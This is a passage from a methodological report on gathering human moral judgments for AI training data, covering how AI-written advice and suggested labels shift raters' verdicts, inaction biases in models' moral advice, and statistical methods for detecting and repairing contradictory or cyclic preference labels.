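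A three-minute discussion among five people takes 15 minutes of paid time, enough for about 90 simple kidney questions at ten seconds each. A cheaper option is to collect private verdicts with short reasons and hold discussions only where some raters mention a relevant fact that others missed. If everyone knows the same facts and still disagrees, discussion may produce agreement, but there would be little reason to prefer the new labels to the old ones.

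## Showing raters considerations or critiques written by AI

A language model can give a rater arguments she hadn't thought of without anyone having to bring five people together. In the brother's tuition case, it could do this in four ways. It could list considerations without taking a side, such as the needs of the two children, the brother's chances of getting a loan and the effect of a refusal on the family. It could write the best case for paying and the best case for refusing. It could criticize the rater's draft verdict, perhaps by pointing out that she never mentioned the children. Or it could recommend an answer.

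The list is closest to pure information and the recommendation to pure persuasion, but even a list can push the rater. If it has five considerations in favor of refusing and two in favor of paying, refusing will look better, even if every item is true. One of the two best cases can be better than the other, even if they are equally long. A critique always argues against the rater's first verdict, so it tends to move lopsided verdicts toward an even split, as an instruction to consider the opposite does. A recommendation is the most intrusive kind of help, but its influence is the easiest to measure, because the people running the project know which way it pushed each rater.

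### Critiques without a checkable error

AI critiques first proved useful for finding errors. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024 OpenAI built a critic model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The researchers had people insert bugs into some of the code, so they knew what the critic should find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist.

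A rater who is told by an AI critic that she gives too little weight to family loyalty can't test the claim the way a programmer can run code to check a reported bug. She may change her verdict because she had overlooked something, or because the critique sounded more confident than she felt. Developers also can't train a moral critic on planted errors, as they can a code critic, except in easy cases, because people won't agree on which verdicts contain the error. If they instead reward the critic whenever a rater changes her mind, they will train it to persuade.

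A rater can still check some claims in a moral critique, such as a claim that she mixed up two patients' waiting times. A project could restrict its AI critic to pointing out facts that the rater misread or left out, and forbid it to comment on how much weight those facts deserve.

### How far advice moves moral verdicts

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Its answers sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one to each participant, who then judged either the switch case or the footbridge case.

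Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it. In the footbridge case, advice attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor" reversed the majority's verdict. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot did not reliably reduce its influence, although it may have reduced it slightly in the footbridge case.

80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. But the verdicts they thought they would have given also depended on which advice they had read, so many of them must have been wrong. Asking raters whether AI advice influenced them therefore won't tell a project whether it did.

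The experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary raters. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. People who remember advice may be the ones it influenced most. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments for or against the sacrifice had more effect.

People who have already given a verdict seem harder to persuade. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, reports four studies of moral advice. In the last, 358 people chose between two options in four dilemmas. After each choice they read two sentences of advice, supposedly from ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and then chose again on a sliding scale. The table shows how many switched sides when the advice opposed their first choice.

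| Case | Advice | People advised against their first choice | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Don't sacrifice the one | 31 | 32% |
| Footbridge | Sacrifice the one | 103 | 5% |
| Switch | Don't sacrifice the one | 52 | 13% |
| Switch | Sacrifice the one | 91 | 13% |
| Helping a neighbor | Altruistic | 48 | 35% |
| Helping a neighbor | Selfish | 97 | 11% |
| Giving to a homeless man | Altruistic | 57 | 25% |
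| Giving to a homeless man | Selfish | 90 | 10% |

Overall, people switched 13.1% of the time when they received opposing advice from the AI and 16.7% of the time when it came from the human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the footbridge case, ten people stopped approving of the sacrifice and five started to approve of it, so approval among those who received opposing advice fell from 23% to 19%.

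Wolff thinks altruistic and norm-based advice works better because it reminds people of standards that society already endorses. But in three of the four cases, the group that switched most often had also started with a clearly less popular choice, and such a choice is more likely to have been made by accident. In the two everyday cases, some people switched even after reading advice that agreed with them, an estimated 7% of those who had made the selfish choice and 3% of those who had made the altruistic one.

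The dissertation also claims that even people who didn't switch sides moved their sliding-scale answers toward the advice. The evidence for this is weak, because nobody used the scale before reading the advice. The comparison also includes only people whose advice opposed their initial view, so those advised to make the sacrifice had all started out against it, and those advised not to had all started out in favor.

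People tend to like moral explanations written by AI. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate pairs of explanations of why an act was right or wrong, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, without saying which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness and intelligence. The human explanations came from undergraduates, but according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), people can also see models' moral advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists. These results suggest that few raters will dismiss a model's arguments as obviously poor, though raters who like an argument won't necessarily change their verdict.

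### Annotators who see suggested labels

The closest evidence from actual labeling work concerns themes in conversations rather than moral verdicts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online annotators. In the main part, annotators labeled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines, choosing from 20 themes such as "not wanting to get the virus." Some worked without AI suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text below the excerpt, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

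When annotators worked without help, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority of the five annotators on each excerpt. When the suggestions were on screen, 81–87% were. The share chosen by all five annotators was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A project that judged quality by agreement between raters would have concluded that quality had improved greatly.

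The suggestions also changed what the annotations implied about the speakers. Unaided annotators marked only four excerpts as showing people who based their vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw suggestions as text marked 19. GPT-4 may have picked out passages that tired annotators missed, or it may have applied the theme more broadly than people did. The experiment can't show which reading was right. It would be even harder to tell which judgment was right in the case of the brother's tuition.

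Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but took longer, averaging 66–79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for those without suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they hadn't stopped reading. A project therefore can't rely on attention checks to find raters who defer to the model.

### Biases in the model's advice

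Raters who follow a model's suggestions can also pick up its biases. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. Many models answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favored doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. They also gave more altruistic answers to the group problems. A second study, with 474 people, found that the models leaned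 toward answering "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The biases toward inaction and toward "no" also appeared in everyday dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole.

The biases seem to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues found them in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without this training or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from trying to make the model behave in ways its company and users considered good. Human ratings of chatbot answers may therefore have helped cause biases that the chatbot could pass on to raters.

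Newer models still show something similar. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) presents 218 pairs of cases in which doing nothing has opposite results. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first case, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" to asking and "no" to objecting. Answering "no" to both favors inaction, whatever happens to the deer.

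The eight main models gave this double "no" in 6–55% of the pairs. In each of three model families, the larger model did so less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it said "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, so a bias toward "yes" had partly replaced the bias toward "no". The double-"no" rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which AI personas with different moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these cases and 17% on a random sample.

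Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. But five additional frontier models also gave the double "no" more often on the selected cases than on random ones, so the bias hadn't disappeared. The test also can't distinguish a bias towards inaction from a bias towards answering "no", because "no" always means inaction. Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would separate the two.

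A project can't assume that an update will fix such problems. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on driverless-car dilemmas and found that updates didn't necessarily bring a model's judgments closer to people's. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to prompt changes as simple as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)."

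Prompts can reduce the preference for inaction, but their effects can be unexpected. When Lee and colleagues told models to answer, argue against their answer and then answer again, the double "no" became more common on average. Telling models to state the relevant moral principle first made the double "no" less common but the double "yes" more common. Projects that have a critic examine its own advice should therefore test the prompt first.

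### The feedback loop between models and labels

If a model influences the labels that train its successor, its biases can last for generations. Let h be the share of unaided raters who say that someone should act in a certain kind of case, and m the share of the model's answers that say so. If raters who see the model's view move a fraction w of the way toward it, the share in the new labels is

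h + w(m − h)

If the next model reproduced these labels exactly, the gap between models and people would shrink with each generation and eventually disappear. But chatbot training seems to add a bias of its own. If each round of training moves the model a further b points away from its labels, the gap between the model and unaided people settles at

b / (1 − w)

If b is 4 points, the gap is 4 points when raters never see the model's view, 8 points when w is 0.5, and 20 points when w is 0.8. A project that compares the model with the assisted labels will find a gap of only 4 points in all three cases, because the labels have moved with the model.

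Schroeder and colleagues saw this false improvement in a single round. They scored GPT-4's labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds extra ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

In that experiment, majorities accepted roughly 70–80% of the suggested labels that unaided majorities had left out. Wolff's participants, who answered before seeing the AI's advice, followed only 13% of the advice that opposed their answers. If w were 0.13, a b of 4 points would produce a gap of only 4.6 points. The two tasks are too different to compare closely, but the calculation shows how much a project could gain by making raters less dependent on the model.

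Some researchers leave the human rater out. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an action each time. They then trained a much smaller model on the results, and it learned to apply utilitarian and deontological reasoning to new dilemmas. People helped select the dilemmas, but Claude decided what each theory required, so any mistake it made about utilitarianism became part of the smaller model's training.

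### Safeguards

As with group discussion, the most important safeguard is to record the rater's own verdict first, so that the project has one label that the model didn't influence. Wolff used this procedure and cites earlier research in which people gave less weight to advice that came after their decision.

The model can also argue both sides at equal length. Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should present arguments on both sides, but their experiment didn't test this. The nearest test is another of Wolff's studies, in which people received advice from both an AI and a human. Participants' choices strongly followed the advice when the two agreed, but participants followed each about half the time when they disagreed. Opposing recommendations may therefore roughly cancel out, but two sentences of advice are much easier to balance than two full arguments. A project could ask people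 who hold each view to edit the case for their own side.

Using several models helps only if they have different biases. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues asked six models from the United States, France and China to rate how wrong the behavior was in 90 short stories. With few exceptions, the models had similar moral profiles. In the vaccine conversations, Llama's labels also matched GPT-4's (F1 = 0.62) better than they matched those of unaided people (F1 = 0.44). A rater who reads the same argument from three models may mistake it for three independent opinions.

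Labeling the text as AI-written is easy and honest, but it does little to protect raters from the text's influence. Labeling did not reliably reduce the effect of the advice in the trolley experiment, and annotators accepted GPT-4's suggestions at similar rates whether or not they knew the source.

A project needs a group of raters who see no AI text, so that it can measure how much the text changes the other raters' verdicts. Schroeder and colleagues could measure the influence of the suggestions only because they had such a group. A project could randomly assign a tenth of its raters to this group and compare their verdicts with the others' second verdicts. If the verdicts differ mainly on cases where the critic pointed out a misread fact, the project has a good reason to use the second verdicts. If they differ just as much where the critic added only arguments, the project should train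 on the first verdicts and keep the second ones as a record of the model's influence.

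## Finding and repairing contradictory verdicts

A rater can contradict herself even if she has never seen AI advice. If she chooses Patient A over Patient B for a kidney, B over C, and C over A, her choices form a loop, and no ranking of the three patients fits all of them. Researchers call such choices intransitive. Analysts can often find these loops in a project's existing labels, then either repair the labels by calculation or ask the rater which answer she wants to change.

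### Looking for contradictions

To find loops, analysts check each set of three options whose pairs have all been compared. If a rater has compared every option with every other, checking sets of three is enough, because any longer loop then includes three options that form a loop of their own. But designers have to plan for these comparisons. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, most questions showed two patients with randomly chosen features, so the same patient seldom came up twice and there were few loops to find. A project could instead invent ten patients and ask about all 45 pairs, giving analysts 120 sets of three to check.

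Matched cases can also reveal contradictions. For example, a rater might excuse a Democratic governor for redrawing voting districts, condemn a Republican governor for doing the same, and agree that party shouldn't matter.

Sometimes a change in the case should affect the verdict, but only in one direction. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 people how a country that was certain to win a war should end it. In one example, using only conventional warfare would kill 6 million soldiers. Bombing that killed 4 million civilians would force an immediate surrender and save almost all the soldiers, and a mixed strategy would fall in between.

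Each person judged 21 such scenarios twice. In one round, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. It would be odd to sacrifice more civilians for volunteers than for conscripts, or to sacrifice fewer civilians when they had supported the war than when they had opposed it. 69% of people never did either. The researchers also simulated people by drawing each answer at random from the real answers to that scenario, and fewer than 1% of the simulated people were as consistent.

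### Loops that come from majority voting

Three raters can each be consistent and still produce a loop when a project combines their votes. In this example, each rater ranks three kidney patients by a different feature.

| Rater | Feature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting time | A | B | C |
| 2 | Years of life gained | B | C | A |
| 3 | Number of dependents | C | A | B |

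Raters 1 and 3 prefer patient A to patient B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a clear winner, but the winners form a loop, which is called the Condorcet paradox. None of the raters has made a mistake, so asking them to be more careful wouldn't help. Even if three raters ranked the patients at random, their majority votes would form a loop only one time in 18, so loops become likely only when raters disagree in a particular pattern.

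Analysts should therefore look for loops in each rater's answers before combining them, which they can't do if each rater sees only one of the three pairs. A survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal what mixture of views a group of raters holds. Raters would have to rank at least three options to reveal that mixture.

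One person can produce the same loop by using several criteria, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. A rater might compare A with B on waiting time, B with C on life expectancy, and C with A on dependents. Language models may do something similar. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, explain loops in models' choices as a mixture of several coherent rankings. On Moral Machine dilemmas, they found that models with different overall rankings could still share some underlying rankings.

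### How many loops noise can explain

A rater with one firm ranking will also produce loops if she sometimes slips. Suppose that she ranks A above B and B above C, and that each of her three answers independently comes out reversed with probability e. A loop can then arise in two ways. She can reverse only her answer about A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)². Or she can reverse her answers about A and B and about B and C but not the one about A and C, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together these give

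e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), and loops should be half as common, with probability e(1 − e). If 12% of repeated questions get two different answers, noise alone should produce loops in about 6% of sets of three. This ratio holds even if some raters are much noisier than others, because it holds for each rater. On the controversial kidney pairs, where e was about 13%, loops should occur about 11% of the time. Random answers would produce loops 25% of the time.

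If a rater produces clearly more loops than noise predicts, the excess needs another explanation. For example, a rater might pick one of the three features in the table at random for each question. She would then prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. Her repeated answers would disagree 44% of the time, so noise would predict loops in 22% of sets, but she would produce them in 33%. The project should find out why she keeps changing her criterion rather than correct her loops as if they were slips.

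The formula often predicts too many loops, because raters are less likely to confuse the best option with the worst than to confuse neighbors. If the slip rate is 13% for A and B and for B and C, but only 2% for A and C, slips produce loops about 3% of the time, while the formula predicts about 8%, half the average disagreement rate. A project that found loops in 8% of its sets might then blame noise for all of them when something else caused some. Repeating all three comparisons and estimating a slip rate for each avoids this problem.

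Loops also reveal only some of the slips. When repeats disagree 12% of the time, about 18% of sets contain at least one slip, but only 6% contain a loop. A rater who reverses only her answer about A and B seems to rank the patients B, A, C, which is wrong but consistent. Similarly, Guzmán and colleagues ran a simulation in which they took people whose answers to the main version of the war scenarios contained no contradictions and changed one answer at random. They found that 39% of the altered sets still contained no contradictions.

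In the most direct test of loops in moral choices, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the answers of all 28 participants were compatible with a single ranking plus noise. They were also compatible with a ranking that varied from one answer to the next, and a statistical comparison favored the varying ranking. A model that allowed very little noise fit badly. *Risky decision making* (2016), a study of choices between gambles, reports that researchers looked for loops predicted by several theories and did not find them. Neither result shows that loops never reflect a person's settled view, but a project should rule out noise and changing criteria before treating a loop as one.

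### Repairing labels by calculation

Suppose 100 raters judge each pair of patients among A, B and C. A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. In tens of votes, the margins are 3, 2 and 1.

The simplest repair is to delete the weakest comparison, C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. With many options and overlapping loops, analysts look for the set of comparisons with the smallest total margin whose removal would break every loop. Computer scientists call this set a minimum feedback arc set. Finding it is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large dataset.

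A Bradley-Terry fit keeps all the comparisons. Here, it gives B and C the same score and A a slightly higher one, which implies that A has a 55% chance of beating either of them. But C beat A in the actual vote, and someone who looked only at the scores would not know that.

Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, ranks the options and measures how poorly the ranking fits the raters' comparisons. It splits each margin into a part that comes from a ranking and a part that forms a loop. When raters have compared every pair equally often, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. If A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1, then A scores (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B scores (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and C scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The ranking therefore puts A ahead by 1, with B and C tied.

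| Comparison | Actual margin | Part from the ranking | Part from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Analysts can check how far to trust the ranking by squaring the margins and adding them up. The actual margins give 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, while the ranking part gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The ranking therefore accounts for a seventh of the variation, and the loop accounts for the rest. Jiang and colleagues think data like these have no reasonable overall ranking.

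Their method can also show which parts of a ranking are inconsistent. They imagine asking gourmets to compare many foods. The answers might form loops among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first. Labels about kidney patients could also form loops among patients with similar claims, even though people widely agree that a young patient who has waited seven years should come before an old one who has waited one. The project could then keep the broad order and treat patients within each group as tied.

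Deletion and HodgeRank disagree about B and C in the voting example because deletion relies on B's direct win over C, while HodgeRank also counts B's heavy loss to A. Neither calculation shows which patient deserves the kidney. Before using either, the project should ask more raters about A and C, since a vote of 55 to 45 could easily be due to chance. If A wins the larger vote, the loop disappears. If 1,000 raters split in the same proportions, the loop is probably real, and the project should check whether it comes from groups of raters with different priorities.

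### Training on loops instead of removing them

Some developers have stopped trying to squeeze every set of comparisons into one ranking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each chatbot reply an ordinary score and also a position that can represent loops. In the simplest version of their model, the position is an angle on a circle, and the preference for A over B depends on

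(rA − rB) + c × sin(θA − θB)

Here r is the score, θ is the angle, and c sets the strength of the loop. Three replies spaced evenly around the circle can beat each other like rock, paper and scissors. The formula reproduces the margins of 3, 2 and 1 exactly when A's score is 1 point ahead, B and C are tied, and c is about 2.3.

The practical gains have been small. On a test in which a preference model picks the best of several replies, the new model scored 1.7 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry with one small language model and 0.9 points higher with another. In one comparison, the score rose almost 0.6 points when a component that should have helped was removed, so part of these gains may be chance. The test also covered areas such as factual accuracy and mathematics, where there is less reason to expect loops than in moral dilemmas. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive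 Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends Bradley-Terry in a similar way, using the mathematics behind HodgeRank.

Accepting loops also requires a new way to choose the chatbot's answer, because there may be no best reply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes an approach by Rémi Munos and colleagues that treats training as a game between two players who each offer a reply. The solution is a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average. In the example with margins of 3, 2 and 1, the chatbot would give C half the time, A a third of the time and B a sixth of the time. C comes up most often, even though deletion ranks it last, because it loses only to B, and B loses to A by the largest margin. If A, B and C were pieces of advice about paying for a brother's graduate school, people who asked the same question would get different advice by chance.

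### Asking the rater to choose

A rater who gives contradictory verdicts may be able to explain that they misread a case or saw a difference that the designers overlooked, which a calculation can't reveal. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people resolve such contradictions by comparing cases, a process they call moral consistency reasoning. Unlike reflective equilibrium, it doesn't require a person to state a general principle.

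Paulo (2019) retells their main example in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*. During the Second World War, the Norwegian resistance fighter Jan Baalsrud collapsed, close to death, at a family's door. The mother thought they should hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the family if they found out. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's place. She was horrified by the idea of anyone surrendering Marius, could see no relevant difference between him and Jan, and decided they had to help.

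She could have restored consistency by concluding that the family in Oslo should surrender Marius too. Campbell and Kumar say that people revise whichever verdict is less tenable, but a labeling project can't measure tenability directly. It could ask raters how confident they are in each verdict, although people can be most confident in their prejudices. The result also depends on whom people see as one of their own. Paulo notes that the comparison worked partly because Jan was a fellow Norwegian, and might have failed if the family had regarded him as an outsider.

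People can also defend both verdicts by pointing to a difference between the cases. The philosopher Peter Singer asks why we think we must ruin a new suit to save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but may buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child abroad. Someone might reply that only one person can save the drowning child, while many could help the starving one. Singer then imagines other people standing around the pond, doing nothing. If we still have to save the child, the number of possible helpers doesn't explain why the verdicts differ.

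A project can follow the same steps with the two governors. It shows the rater both of her verdicts and asks whether any difference between the cases justifies the different verdicts. If she says that the Republican's map affected more voters, the project changes the Democrat's case so that the map affects just as many voters, and asks again. If she finds no difference that justifies them, she can change either verdict or say that she can't decide. The project should randomize which verdict appears first, so that the order doesn't influence which one she drops.

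### The evidence that people reason this way

Campbell and Kumar support their account with the order effects in trolley cases. They suggest that people who have just condemned the push approve less often of diverting the trolley because they see no relevant difference and want to treat the cases alike. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that none of these studies tested consistency reasoning. One other possible explanation is that the first case draws attention to a chain of cause and effect that people then notice in the second.

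Rehren and Blunden also consider the effects too small to explain major changes in moral belief, such as the turn against slavery. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the order of the cases moved ratings of the switch case by about half a point on a seven-point scale, much less than a change from approving of slavery to condemning it. Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no data on either point.

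These objections matter less to a labeling project than to a theory of history. Project staff can prompt raters to compare cases instead of waiting for them to do it, and a half-point shift is enough to reverse some close verdicts. But the staff would still need to know whether the revised verdicts last, which order effects don't show.

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked 195 online workers to judge several stories. For half of them, the last story was about killing a healthy person to give his organs to five dying patients, which almost everyone rejects. All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, the principle that people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives."

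Participants who had read the transplant story agreed less with the principle (d = 0.79). When 67 of the participants came back about six hours later, the difference remained (d = 0.59). A second experiment repeated the result and added groups who rated the principle only after the delay. In these groups, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read the transplant story had a 67% chance of agreeing more than one who had, compared with 50% if the story had made no difference. They had no earlier rating to stay consistent with, so a wish to repeat themselves can't explain the gap.

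About two-thirds of the people who started each experiment didn't return, though their first ratings didn't differ reliably from those of people who did. Six hours is also a short test of whether a moral belief lasts. Some participants may have reinterpreted the principle rather than changed their minds, since "whatever means necessary" sounds reasonable until someone mentions killing a patient for his organs. Even then, a project that asks raters to approve principles would have a reason to show them a difficult case before recording their agreement.

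### The verdicts that people give up

When two verdicts conflict, people seem more likely to give up the approving one. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviewed earlier studies and found that people's approval of an act often fell after they had judged an act they condemned, while their condemnation hardly changed. In one study, 94% approved of diverting the trolley when they judged that case first, and 78% did when they judged it just after the footbridge case. Approval of pushing the stranger off the footbridge was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

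Wiegmann and colleagues expected people to carry a condemning verdict over to the next case more readily if the two cases were similar. They put three intermediate cases between the footbridge and the switch, so that only a little changed at each step, and their results largely confirmed the overall pattern. A project that leads raters from case to case in this way may get more consistent answers simply because it started with an act that people condemn.

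Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) found in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* that people who see the two cases together also become less willing to act, tending to reject both diverting the trolley and pushing the stranger. But when participants had to choose between two harmful acts, they preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive. The direction of the change therefore depends on whether raters can choose to do nothing. In these experiments, as in the order studies, asking for consistency while leaving that option open would probably have made a dataset more norm-based.

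Philosophers disagree about whether to revise the principle or the verdict when a principle conflicts with a verdict on a case. Generalists usually keep the principle, and particularists usually keep the verdict. Lerner (2013, *Philosophical Perspectives*) argues against generalism by pointing out that people often accept false general statements. Many agree that all ducks lay eggs, for example, although male ducks don't. Someone may accept "always save the most lives" in the same loose way, without having considered killing one person to transplant their organs into several others. But verdicts can also be unreliable, for example by changing with the order of the cases, so a project has no good reason to always favor one over the other. It should record how often raters revise each.

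### Whether every loop is a mistake

All these repairs are based on the assumption that moral comparisons should be transitive, which the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny. Their best-known examples start with something terrible, such as a year of torture. Most people would say that two years of slightly milder pain is worse. Four years of pain that is slightly milder again seems worse still, and so on, until the pain is only a mild headache that lasts for an enormous number of years. If "worse than" were transitive, the headache would have to be worse than the torture. Most people think the torture is worse, so their judgments form a cycle.

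Temkin explains these loops by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. On his view, a long pain can be worse than a shorter, slightly more intense one, but no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as torture. *Intransitive Ethics* argues that any minimally plausible ethical theory will produce such loops, including every version of utilitarianism except the least plausible. If this is right, a calculation that removes a loop by deleting one of the comparisons replaces a true verdict with a false one.

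One reply is that the argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing every grain does, so at least one harmless-looking step must be wrong. *Intransitive Ethics* rejects this comparison because people who judge two years of milder pain to be worse can see a clear difference between the two options and think it matters.

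The economist Robin Hanson makes a statistical objection in the blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible*. If one in a million people who look at clouds mistakenly reports an alien spaceship, a few real spaceships would not noticeably change the number of reports. Moral intuitions are also noisy, so they would produce loops whether or not moral truth contains any. Since most of our comparisons fit a ranking, Hanson concludes that error is the best explanation of any particular loop. He cites no data to show that noise would produce about as many loops as we see, but a labeling project could test this claim with the loop-rate formula.

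Hanson's argument is convincing for a loop that appears once. It is weaker for the torture example, because many people accept every step and still accept them all after they see the problem. Repeating the questions helps to separate one-off loops from persistent ones. If repeats disagree 12% of the time, asking each question three times and keeping the majority answer reduces the loops that noise would produce from 6% to about 1%. The project could then show the remaining loops to the raters who produced them. If a rater understands the conflict and still stands by all three answers, the loop reflects her considered view.

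The economist Tyler Cowen, whose comments on Temkin's book Hanson quotes, thinks many moral comparisons have no right answer. *Moral preference reversals* gives some psychological support for a related idea, that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot to fit the task. If a rater has no settled ranking, asking her repeatedly won't reveal one. A hospital with one kidney still has to choose among A, B and C, but it can use a fair lottery instead of treating the labels as a ranking.

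### Consistent but wrong

Guzmán and colleagues also counted contradictions within each version of the war scenarios. People contradict themselves if one of their choices implies that one outcome is better than another, and their later choices imply the reverse. In each version, between 71% and 78% of people never contradicted themselves, although random answers would have produced a median of 61 contradictions. Even among those who chose compromises, about 60% had none.

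But 367 people chose the same extreme every time in both versions. Some always spared every civilian, however many soldiers died, and others always sacrificed as many civilians as the scenario allowed. Both groups were consistent, but they gave opposite answers to each other on every question, so at least one group was wrong every time.

Repairing contradictions can even remove the only correct answer. Suppose a rater judges ten matched pairs of job applicants, chooses the white applicant in nine and the Black applicant in one, and agrees that race shouldn't matter. A program that makes her verdicts consistent with as few changes as possible will reverse her one choice of the Black applicant. All ten labels will then favor the white applicant, and a model trained on them will learn her bias more reliably than before.

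## Testing the cleaned labels and handling the disagreement that remains

Other cleaning procedures can also make labels worse while making them look better, so a project should compare its cleaned labels with labels that similar raters gave without going through the procedure.

### A randomized comparison

Suppose the project wants to test the debiasing question. Before each verdict on a governor's new districts, it asks raters whether they would judge the same way if he belonged to the other party. The project shows the question to a random half of its raters, because people who chose the slower procedure themselves might already be more patient or less partisan. Both groups judge the same cases, and the designers vary the governor's party at random.

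Before collecting any labels, the designers write down what they expect. They might predict that raters will treat the two parties more alike and that overall acceptance will barely change. Without a written prediction, they could call any change the removal of a bias.

They then compare the two groups on four measures, which apply most of the earlier tests of a corrected verdict.

| Measure | Sign of improvement |
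|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that accept the districts | None by itself |
| Effect of irrelevant factors, such as the governor's party | The effect shrinks |
| Answers to repeated questions | Raters contradict themselves less |
| Blind choice between a rater's own two verdicts | Raters prefer the debiased verdict |

For the blind choice, raters judge some cases again a few weeks later, using the other procedure. If a rater's two verdicts differ, the project later shows her both in random order, without saying which procedure produced each, and asks which one she stands by. If the differences are only slips, raters should pick the debiased verdict about half the time. A clear preference for it suggests that they endorse the correction, although a rater who openly favors her own party may prefer the biased verdict. The other three measures should use only first-round verdicts, since raters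 who saw the debiasing question in the first round may remember it in the second.

### How many verdicts the test needs

To compare two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

verdicts. The 7.85 comes from two common choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the bracket is 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,560. A shift from 50% to 70% takes only about 90. To detect a shift of 2.5 points, roughly what the deliberation studies found on average, each group would need about 6,300.

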